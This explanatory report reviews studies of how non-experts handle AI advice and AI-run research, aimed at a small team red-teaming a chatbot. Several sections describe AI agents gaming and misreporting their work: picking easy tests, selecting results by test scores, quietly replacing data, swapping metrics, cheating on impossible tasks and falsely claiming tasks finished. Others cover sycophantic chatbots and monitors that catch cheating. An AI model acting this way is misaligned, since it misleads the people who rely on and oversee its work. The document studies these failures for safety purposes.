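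Luo and colleagues invented a task so that it could not have appeared in the underlying language models' training data. Each item is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule labels each row as accepted or rejected. The rule may combine several conditions, such as exactly three triangles, a red symbol in fourth place and an even number of squares, and it accepts only rows that meet them all. The AI systems had to develop a method for predicting the label. Because the researchers controlled the rule, the data and the difficulty, they could test separately for four mistakes that might not be visible in a finished paper.

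One problem was the choice of easy tests. The researchers gave the systems a list of 20 datasets of graded difficulty, with meaningless names and the best previous score on each, and asked them to pick four. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, although the order changed from run to run. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see the previous scores, compared with 18.0% when the researchers withheld them.

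To check whether test answers had leaked into training, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that had learned the rule perfectly should then score about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that it had seen the flipped answers. Neither system trained on the test answers. But when the researchers inspected the 40 runs, they found 7 in which the system had replaced the supplied data with part of it or with data it had generated, and the resulting papers did not always mention the change. Three of these 7 runs reported 100% accuracy.

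To test for misuse of metrics, Luo and colleagues defined two equally valid measures of accuracy. One gave more weight to rows with many different shapes, the other to rows with many different colours, and the flipped labels made one measure look worse than the other. They found no evidence that either system deliberately reported the flattering measure; the choices were arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs when the prompt listed it first, but reported both measures in 17 of 20 runs when the colour measure came first. The AI Scientist v2 replaced both requested measures with others in 16 of 40 runs.

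The most serious result concerned how the systems choose which experiment to report. Normal practice is to choose between versions using training and validation data, and to use the test data once, at the end. The researchers gave each system five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate on training and validation data had the worst test score. A system that followed normal practice would have made the same choices as before.

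| Candidate the system selected | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

An assistant with a true failure rate of 2% has about a 13% chance of showing no failures on the letting team's 100 attack messages. If an AI system trains five such assistants, tests each on an independent set of 100 messages and reports the one with the best score, the chance that the reported assistant shows no failures rises to about 51% (1 − 0.87^5 ≈ 0.50 with rounded figures). The sentence "the selected version had no failures in 100 attacks" would then be true, even though each of the five assistants still has a 2% failure rate.

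Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could spot the four mistakes afterwards. For each mistake, it judged 200 projects, half with the mistake and half without. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. For data leakage, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%.

Even the better auditor flagged 30% of the sound projects. If 100 of 1,000 projects contained a given mistake, it would correctly flag about 78 and wrongly flag 270. The researchers planted some of the mistakes because leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own output. Planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

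Both systems date from 2025, were tested on an artificial task, and ran on language models that newer ones have surpassed, so the percentages are probably out of date. The selection problem may last longer. It arises partly because test results are available to both systems when they pick a winner, and a more capable model in the same setup would still have access to them.

### Work that claims to be finished

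*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 Redwood Research essay by Ryan Greenblatt, describes similar problems in everyday use. In his experience, AI systems oversell their work, fail to mention problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. He sees this mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program can't easily check. When he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published paper's experiments and try some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so in its output. If he asked whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically answered right away that it hadn't.

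Greenblatt found that a second AI system, used as a reviewer, assessed the first system's work reasonably well in straightforward cases. In other cases, the first system's write-up convinced the reviewer that the work had succeeded, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer exactly which kind of cheating to look for. He suspects that training has rewarded AI systems for making work look complete on tasks where graders could not tell whether it was.

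The Redwood Research essay describes one researcher's experience, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and does not count errors systematically. The researcher, Greenblatt, saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some kinds of task, but he wasn't sure how widely that applied. He often leaves the AI to work alone for long periods on very hard problems, which he says is unusual, and he expects fewer such failures when a person works closely with it on ordinary programming. He gave about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but thought it very likely to persist on work where experts often disagree and checking the work is hardly easier than doing it.

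People who replied to the essay disagreed about what the behaviour means. One, who works at an AI company, argued that current models do not strategically cover up their mistakes and generally admit them when asked. Greenblatt agreed that models generally admit mistakes when asked, but was less sure that they don't strategically cover them up. Another commenter thought the failures fell somewhere between misaligned behaviour and lack of ability. Others had seen the same thing in their own work, including a model that repeatedly reported that a reorganisation of code was complete while most of the program still used the old version. The five don't have to settle this disagreement, because a false report that work is finished leads them to the same launch decision whatever caused it.

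Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who write about the risks of automating alignment research, cite two figures for impossible tasks from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat on 45% of such tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed 29%. The figures describe different behaviours, so they don't rank the models, and they don't apply to ordinary requests, most of which have an honest solution. But a novice can set an impossible task without knowing it, such as "Use these 200 test messages to prove that the assistant is safe for every tenant." The correct reply is that no analysis of 200 messages could prove this.

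### When a benchmark decides

The best results so far come from alignment work with a clear score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong). The work was done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and the agents ran on the company's Claude Opus 4.8.

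Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each one searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. A geometric mean is zero if any share is zero, so an agent could not score well by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

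For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size. Experienced researchers submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

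A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent ran the same method again, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 became a reported method. This rate is much lower than the system cards give for impossible tasks, but these agents could make real progress, and they worked under tight controls. One monitor read their code before each run, and the operating system blocked their access to the hidden benchmark.

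Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general ability, and all ten reported methods passed. Yet the models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The check missed these falls because its samples were so small that it could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The researchers explain this in an appendix, but a novice who read only that the methods "largely" preserve general capability would probably not look for it.

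People also did much of the work that made the agents' success possible. They chose the benchmarks and inspected roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from each before including it. The choice mattered because the improvement did not generalise when the agents trained against a single benchmark. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to hard-to-supervise tasks, where there are no clear success criteria and human judgement is systematically flawed.

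### When no benchmark exists

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on research questions that had no score to improve. They were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One, about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them, is close to alignment practice. The other is how to detect that a model is receiving data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

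The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 and the detection paper 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines, and the reviewers found their opening hypotheses reasonable. The problem was the agents' judgement. Both dropped promising ideas after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5 hours. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data, saw them fail, and concluded that no such method could work, which its reviewer called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

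AI reviewers criticised the agents' drafts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. These reviews raised many of the points that the human experts later made, such as the hand-picked examples, but mixed them with many minor complaints. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A team of five that received such a paper would see its worst flaw in a long list of limitations, with nothing to show that it mattered most.

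Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results, so dishonesty does not explain why the agents' conclusions were unsound. On five occasions a helper agent reported something false, and each time the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught it before the final draft. This is a more favourable picture of the agents' honesty than Greenblatt's, perhaps because the model was newer or because of those instructions.

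Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed, and they disclose this as a possible bias. A rerun of the detection question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the result doesn't seem limited to one model. But Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and conference-level research has to meet a higher standard than a small company's safety check.

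Some of the letting team's work resembles the task in Chen and colleagues' experiment. For example, the team might want to reduce how many of a set of 500 messages get a tenant's address out of the assistant, without lowering its score on a set of ordinary questions. Success at this is easy to measure, and an AI system may well do it better than the team could. But before anyone can measure whether the assistant is safe for tenants, someone has to choose the messages, the grader and the pass mark. If the team leaves those choices to the AI system as well, a good score will depend on decisions that nobody with experience has examined.

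## Do people without expertise notice when AI advice is wrong?

In the most relevant experiments, people without expertise usually don't notice when AI advice is wrong, though none of those experiments used alignment work. In the closest one, *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 undergraduates debugged two machine-learning models with the help of a chatbot. Most had taken an introductory machine-learning course, but they averaged about three correct answers on a quiz of five basic questions, so they were novices in the same sense as the letting team.

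Bo and colleagues planted four errors in each of two training scripts, one for a model that predicted whether a person had a high income and one for a model that predicted the quality of a wine. In the income script, one class of people outnumbered the other ten to one and nothing compensated for it. Nothing stopped the model from memorising its training examples (overfitting) either. The wine script mixed measurements on very different scales and included a few extreme values. Both scripts ran and printed scores, so the students saw weak models rather than error messages.

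Each student repaired one script with an agreeable chatbot and the other with a chatbot that corrected mistakes. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. For each chatbot, another language model that had the list of planted errors worked out what the student had misunderstood and passed this to the chatbot. The agreeable chatbot also had instructions to go along with the student. An outside expert compared the chatbots' answers to questions that contained a misconception, and judged the correcting chatbot more accurate in 83% of cases and the agreeable one in 7%.

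The researchers scored each repaired model by its F1, a measure that combines how many of the target cases a model finds with how many of the cases it flags are right. They then calculated how far the student had closed the gap between the broken model and a fully repaired one:

relative improvement = (student's F1 − broken model's F1) / (repaired model's F1 − broken model's F1)

Students closed 49.3% of the gap on average with the correcting chatbot and 4.8% with the agreeable one. The 4.8% is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Individual results varied widely (the standard deviations were 41 and 63 percentage points), and some students must have finished with a worse model than they started with.

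The students put misconceptions into their questions about equally often with both chatbots, and they relied on both to a similar degree. The difference was in the chatbots' replies. Students rated their confidence in 12 statements about the task before and after each session. The correcting chatbot moved their wrong beliefs towards the truth, while the agreeable one produced no significant change in them. Neither had much effect on beliefs that were already right.

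One student began with a mistaken idea about the wine model and got code from the chatbot that had nothing to do with the real faults. The student took the code as a sign that the idea was right and spent several rounds trying and failing to make it run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

The letting team could easily do the same. Suppose the product manager thinks that angry complaints in the training data have made the assistant rude, and asks the AI system for a script to remove them. An agreeable system writes the script, and the engineers fix it if it crashes. Everyone feels that the work is moving forward, even though nobody has asked whether the complaints caused the rudeness.

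### What the students noticed

After both sessions, the researchers asked the students whether the chatbots had differed. Of the 24 students, 17 missed the sycophancy. Twelve of them saw no difference, and five attributed the difference to something else, such as formatting or the depth of the explanations. Only the other seven described anything like sycophancy. On average, the students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable.

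The question behind the 17 in 24 figure was about the chatbots' general manner, not about each wrong piece of advice, so the figure is not a detection rate. A student might reject a bad suggestion without thinking the chatbot too agreeable. Conversely, the student who just followed the chatbot was among the seven who could describe the difference afterwards. But that student had a second chatbot to compare it with, which a team with one AI adviser would not have.

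The students had some sense that their work had gone worse with the agreeable chatbot, since they rated their own models as more improved after working with the correcting one. But several wrongly attributed the difference to how they had asked their questions, and one thought the poor result came from asking the agreeable chatbot uninformed questions.

A chatbot that corrects people doesn't solve this by itself. One student believed that the income model couldn't be overfitting because it used only six features. The correcting chatbot correctly said that it was overfitting. The student ignored the warning, left the fault in place and later rated the chatbot as less reliable because of the warning. The script had printed the evidence, in the scores for the training data and the test data, but the student lacked the knowledge to interpret it. A large gap between the two scores is the usual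 sign of overfitting.

The experiment has limits that matter for the letting team. Its participants were 24 students at one university, who had 10 to 15 minutes per script. Bo and colleagues increased one chatbot's sycophancy, and the other was unusually well informed because it received a diagnosis of the student's misconceptions based on the answer key. The gap between 4.8% and 49.3% is therefore probably larger than a team would see between two commercial systems. GPT-4.1 is also a 2025 model, and newer ones may agree less readily or make fewer mistakes.

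The students also had to write down their own ideas about the faults before they started, and the researchers encouraged them to raise those ideas with the chatbot. In pilot sessions, both chatbots behaved similarly when people simply asked what was wrong with the code. Sycophancy does harm when the user has a wrong idea and expresses it. When the five have no idea of their own, any mistakes in the advice will originate with the AI system.

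### When the explanation becomes the evidence

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested how people handle an AI system's own mistakes. They showed 623 members of the public without medical training 12 photographs of skin each and asked them to decide whether each photograph showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. An AI system also gave its answer for each photograph, and 10 of its 12 answers were correct. Participants made one decision with its help and one without.

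The researchers showed some participants only the system's answer and a confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the system, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with working unaided.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 images |
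|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence level | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Answer and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Answer and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Answer and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

People gained the most from correct AI answers, and lost the most from wrong ones, when the answers came with written explanations. The explanation added 4.8 points to the gain and 6.5 to the loss. Most of the effect came from the answer itself, since people who saw only the answer still lost 14.6 points when it was wrong.

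The overall gain depends on how often the AI system is right. With ten right answers and two wrong ones, the average gain for written explanations is (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12, or about 7.7 points. If the two effects stayed the same, the system would do more harm than good at any accuracy below about 61%, the value of a at which 13.4a = 21.1(1 − a). Lay people who can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would have trouble knowing whether its accuracy was above or below 61%.

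The explanations seldom contained invented details. More often they matched an ambiguous feature to the textbook criteria for the wrong disease. In one case the system mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Someone without training could see the mismatch in the photograph and feel that they had checked the diagnosis. When the system was right, the public's preference for written explanations over the other kinds was more noticeable among explanations that three dermatologists had scored as poor.

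Xu gave a reason for this in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article by his department, Columbia DBMI, about the version of the study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. He said that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, but for a beginner it "may become part of the evidence that convinces them". Zewe reported for MIT News, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that lay people were more confident in their wrong answers when a language model had helped them.

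An explanation of the letting team's test results could work the same way. The AI system might write that 4 of 200 attacks succeeded, that all four used odd wording, and that tenants rarely write like that. The team could open the four conversations and confirm the odd wording. This would make them surer of a conclusion that doesn't follow from it, because a person who wants somebody else's address can learn to write oddly.

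### Physicians and medical students

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, whose accuracy changed very little when the AI system was wrong, whatever kind of explanation came with its suggestions. The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in each photograph, and could enter up to three possibilities. Without help, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time, and the AI system raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The researchers conclude that expertise protected the physicians, who used the system to check a diagnosis they already had in mind.

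That may be so, but the physicians' accuracy may also have held steady because it was already low. At 11.5%, it could not fall by the 21 points that lay participants lost. The lay participants chose between two options and got about 70% right alone, so they had many more correct answers to lose. A physician who would have misdiagnosed a case anyway could copy the system's mistake without affecting the score. The steady result therefore shows that wrong advice did little damage to accuracy on this task, but not that physicians recognised it as wrong.

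The physicians also rejected a good deal of correct advice. The system was correct in about 79% of cases on average, but physicians using it had the right disease among their three answers in about 60%. So in at least roughly a fifth of cases, the system had the right answer and the physician didn't list it. Some of this caution is sensible, since the physicians couldn't know in advance how good the system was. Still, part of their resistance to errors seems to have been resistance to the AI system in general.

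Because the two groups' tasks were not comparable, the researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI system more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This is better evidence that experience helps, because students and physicians faced the same kind of case. It doesn't show how students compare with the public, who never attempted that task.

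The size of the difference is harder to interpret because the study's measure of deference also depends on what participants know. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were never right on a case that the system got wrong. After adjustment for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students. But someone can meet that definition without deferring to the system. If a physician has an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each case correctly alone and sees two cases that the system gets wrong, they will miss both about 78% of the time (0.885² ≈ 0.78), even without seeing the system's advice.

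The same problem affects the study's finding that the people who deferred most were the least accurate on their own. Among the public, deferential participants got 65.8% of the images right without help, compared with 72.5% for the rest. Part of that gap comes from how the study defines deference, since people who know less are more likely to miss the cases that would have kept them from being classed as deferential. Whatever explains the gap, the practical result for a small team is much the same, because a person who can't answer a question alone will have trouble catching a wrong answer to it.

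### Seeing the answer first

Half of Xu and colleagues' participants looked at each photograph and decided before they saw the AI system's suggestion. The other half saw the suggestion first, decided, and then reconsidered with it hidden. Seeing the suggestion first increased the share of deferential participants by an average of 8.4 percentage points among the public. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who received written explanations. Columbia DBMI's article presents this as the physicians' weak point.

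The finding is plausible, since a suggestion can shape what people look for in a picture, but the evidence is weak. Among the public, the increase was not statistically significant after adjustment for other differences. The 153 physicians were split among eight combinations of order and explanation, about 19 in each, so a difference of 19 points amounts to three or four people. By the second decision, when everyone had received the same information, average accuracy was the same for both orders in both groups.

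### Losing "I don't know"

The best answer the letting team can give to many questions is "we don't know". Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how access to an AI system affects people's willingness to give that answer.

Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer. Some could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, whose name they never saw. The researchers chose the questions because this model got them wrong almost every time.

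In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time with it. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. Whether people asked for the advice made little difference. When it appeared on the screen unrequested, the share who declined fell from 35% to 1%.

Across the experiments, excluding participants paid for accuracy, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with it answered 9.2% correctly. Participants in one experiment also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

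These results don't estimate how much harm AI advice does in ordinary use, because the advice was wrong by design and anyone who followed it did worse. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on three newer models, including GPT-5.5, the models often answered correctly, except on the hardest question. The researchers also note that nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI system is usually right.

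People in the experiments put up little resistance to wrong answers. Many had no idea what colour the uniform was, and a fluent sentence was enough to convince them. Others knew the colour or could have worked it out. Ignorance can't explain the fall from 27.5% to 9.2%, which means the advice displaced correct answers that people would have given by themselves.

In the letting team, the support lead might ask whether 4 successful attacks in 200 is acceptable for a product like theirs. Without an AI system, the question would probably go unanswered until the team found someone to ask. With one, they get an answer in seconds and may never discover that the question needed a specialist. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether teaching people how AI systems fail would restore the doubt.

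### Doctors with nothing to go on

In Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, doctors did no better than the public at spotting a faulty medical AI system, which suggests that their expertise did not protect them. Doctors recruited online decided whether to give an invented drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as hardly sensitive. After each decision, the doctor saw at once whether the patient recovered.

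The labels made no difference to whether patients recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated how effective the drug had been for each group on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients treated | "Hardly sensitive" patients treated | Rated effect, "highly sensitive" | Rated effect, "hardly sensitive" | Correct rating for both |
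|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that worked | 89.3% | 55.7% | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug | 78.3% | 36.8% | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors followed the labels, and even after 60 outcomes they had not learned that the labels were wrong. In the second experiment, they also came to believe that an ineffective drug worked. Lay people behaved the same way in an earlier study by Vinas and colleagues, but the new study had no lay group for a direct comparison.

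Part of the reason may be that the doctors' choices limited what they could learn. To find out that the drug was useless, a doctor had to compare treated patients with untreated ones. The average doctor in the second experiment treated 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and left 6 or 7 untreated. About 16 of the treated patients would have recovered, which makes the drug look effective, and the 4 or 5 recoveries among the untreated are easy to overlook.

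A team that follows AI advice on testing could make the same mistake. If the AI system labels long conversations as low risk, the five will test few of them and find few failures there. They may then take the low count as proof that the label was right.

Xu and colleagues' physicians were looking at real skin diseases, but the disease in this experiment was invented, so nothing these doctors knew about medicine could help them. The two results therefore need not contradict each other. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following a label may be reasonable when there is nothing else to go on, and that doctors learn to trust established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The recoveries should have given the doctors a reason, but interpreting them correctly takes skill in weighing evidence, and the experiment selected people for their profession rather than for that skill.

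The two studies suggest that expertise helps when it is relevant to the question and does little otherwise. The letting team's two engineers are experts at building software, but they may be no better at spotting wrong advice on a plan for manipulating a chatbot through friendly conversation than the doctors were with the invented disease. This matters because the other three members might naturally leave the red-teaming plan to them.

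### Not knowing or not trying

Some of the people in these experiments may have missed errors because they had no reason to look for them. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) tried to explain why some studies find strong automation bias and others find hardly any. Many of the studies that found strong bias used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. They judged matters they knew nothing about and had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias also appeared when people with relevant training did a task that was not part of their job, such as medical students labelling articles by topic. It was much weaker or absent among experts doing something close to their real work.

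Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the automation bias in experiments comes from participants who have no incentive to review the advice properly. If so, these experiments may overstate the letting team's automation bias, because its five members will have to answer for their assistant and so have good reason to care whether its advice is right.

Experts doing their own work have both knowledge and motivation, though, and either could explain their better results. Ziadeh and Knoche also note that the studies that found automation bias mostly involved predictions about the future, which are harder to make.

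Marcoccia and colleagues' later experiments separate the two causes more cleanly, because they changed the incentive and left people's knowledge of films alone. In three of the five experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The share of correct answers was as follows:

| Experiment | Without AI, no payment | With AI, no payment | Without AI, payment | With AI, payment |
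|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, with payment reminders | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, advice shown automatically | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The payment incentive made people more careful with the advice. In Study 3 they consulted the AI system on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and the share who declined to answer with AI available rose from 2% to 8%. The incentive also narrowed the accuracy gap between people with and without AI by between about a tenth and a third, from 18 to 16 percentage points in Study 2, from 17 to 11 in Study 3 and from 20 to 13 in Study 4.

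The rest of the gap cost participants money. In Study 2, people with AI and payment answered 17% of questions correctly, declined 2% and got the other 81% wrong. Under the payment rule, they lost an average of 6.4 cents per question, compared with 1.3 cents for people without AI. Declining was free, so people with AI would have done better to decline every question.

In Studies 3 and 4, the 10-cent payment made no difference to people who worked without AI, since an incentive can't help someone remember a detail they never noticed, such as the colour of a uniform. Study 2 is an exception, with a rise from 28% to 33%. On the whole, though, the incentive worked by getting people to use knowledge they would otherwise have set aside in favour of the AI system's answer, and it helped much less when they had no such knowledge.

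The payments were very small, and Marcoccia and colleagues don't know whether larger ones, or a threat to someone's reputation, would have a larger effect. They also didn't record whether people who rejected the advice had looked up the answer elsewhere. They mention related experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), in which people who consulted a faulty AI system became less accurate and more confident. Incentives did not remove that effect either.

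A rough model shows why effort and knowledge matter to different degrees for different people. Suppose that someone catches an error only if they examine the advice and also recognise the error when they see it:

detection rate = share of advice examined × share of errors recognised on examination

Suppose, as an invented example, that the five examine half of the advice they get about red teaming and recognise 10% of the errors in what they examine. They would then detect 5% of all the errors. If they examined all of the advice, they would detect 10%, and of the 4 wrong pieces of advice in the earlier example, they would miss 3.6 on average instead of 3.8. With the same increase in effort, a specialist who recognises 80% of errors would go from detecting 40% to detecting 80%, and would miss 0.8 on average instead of 2.4.

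The formula probably understates how much of the problem is lack of knowledge, because it leaves out the effect of knowledge on what people choose to examine. An experienced red-teamer who sees a plan made up entirely of single messages will stop and look harder even without an incentive, while a novice will see nothing odd and read on.

It also implies that a team will detect some kinds of wrong advice more often than others. The engineers in the letting team may well question a script that deletes half the archive, and the support lead may notice that an attack message doesn't sound like any tenant who has written in. Both would be using knowledge they already have, and a reminder to check carefully could help in those cases. They have much less relevant knowledge for judging the AI system's advice on how many attacks are enough, or its claim that its grader is accurate enough to trust.

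## Does AI help leave beginners better off despite the errors they miss?

A team can miss most of the errors in an AI system's advice and still do better than it would alone, provided the advice is right much more often than the team is. Researchers test for this with uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI help. In three large studies published in February 2026, AI help greatly improved beginners' answers to written biology problems, but brought little or no measurable gain in a physical laboratory or on medical questions.

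### What an uplift study measures

Uplift is the gain over what similar people can achieve with ordinary tools. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) measured it against web search in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They asked non-experts to write plans in four hazardous fields, and experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI. The experts rated some AI-assisted plans as equal to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed a material gain in only one field. So a high rating for AI-assisted work doesn't show how much the AI added.

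Gupta and colleagues also measured help with writing a new plan separately from help with improving an existing one. The letting-software team could ask an AI system for a complete red-teaming plan, or write its own and ask what is missing. A gain from one doesn't guarantee a gain from the other.

An uplift study doesn't measure the detection rate. Suppose that the AI system's advice is right in a share *a* of cases. People give the right final answer in a share *k* of those cases, and in a share *c* of the cases where the advice is wrong. Then:

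accuracy with AI = ak + (1 − a)c

A group can score higher with AI help even if it never overcomes a wrong answer. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and a group uses 75% of the good advice but never recovers from bad advice. The group gets 60% of its answers right (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6). If it would have got only 40% right alone, it has gained 20 percentage points. A group that gets 60% right whether the advice is good or bad would have the same overall score, so that score alone doesn't show how well a group handles bad advice.

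### More right answers, but most still wrong

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult computer-based biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task. Ten of them, mostly without a science background, alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and each worked either only with AI or only without it. People working with AI could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while those working without it could use the web.

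Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. At 5% accuracy, the odds are 1 right answer to 19 wrong ones, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives about 1 to 4.6, or about 18% accuracy. The researchers' adjusted figures are about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, so novices were roughly three and a half times as accurate with AI. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, which implies about 12% to 27% accuracy with AI if accuracy without it is 5%. Even the lower end is a large gain, although people with AI still got more than four fifths of their answers wrong.

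Novices with AI also beat experts who worked without it on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on most of those tests.

The models usually scored higher alone than the novices did with their help:

| Set of questions | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology methods | 25.3% | 49.2% |
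| General laboratory research | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Practical microbiology | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard exam questions) | 27.8% | 21.1% (best), 10.7% (average) |

Humanity's Last Exam is the main exception, and Zhang and colleagues think working back and forth with a model may be especially useful on open-ended questions. The evidence is thin. The test contributed only 18 questions, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early because a few participants had found some of its questions online.

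In their written responses, 83.1% of the novices described some attempt to verify what the models told them, and 51.9% expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Zhang and colleagues did not count how many wrong answers people recognised, so these figures don't show how well the checks worked. The confidence ratings suggest that people missed many errors. When people with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without AI.

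The researchers suggest that novices may have scored below the models partly because they trusted the models too little. People who deferred more tended to do better, which is expected when a model is right more often than its user. But if novices can't tell good advice from bad, deferring more also means accepting more of the model's mistakes.

### Faster progress, few finished procedures

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI help carries over to physical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the web alone or the web plus the leading models of mid-2025. For eight weeks, participants worked in a laboratory for four hours a day without human guidance, trying to complete five tasks, three of which formed the core sequence.

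Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial cannot rule out a substantial benefit or harm. The 95% interval runs from about a quarter of the unaided success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

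Other results point to a modest benefit. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with AI also succeeded about six days earlier. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A later analysis that pooled the tasks put the success rate with AI at about 1.4 times the rate without it, but the plausible range (0.74 to 2.62) includes the possibility of no effect.

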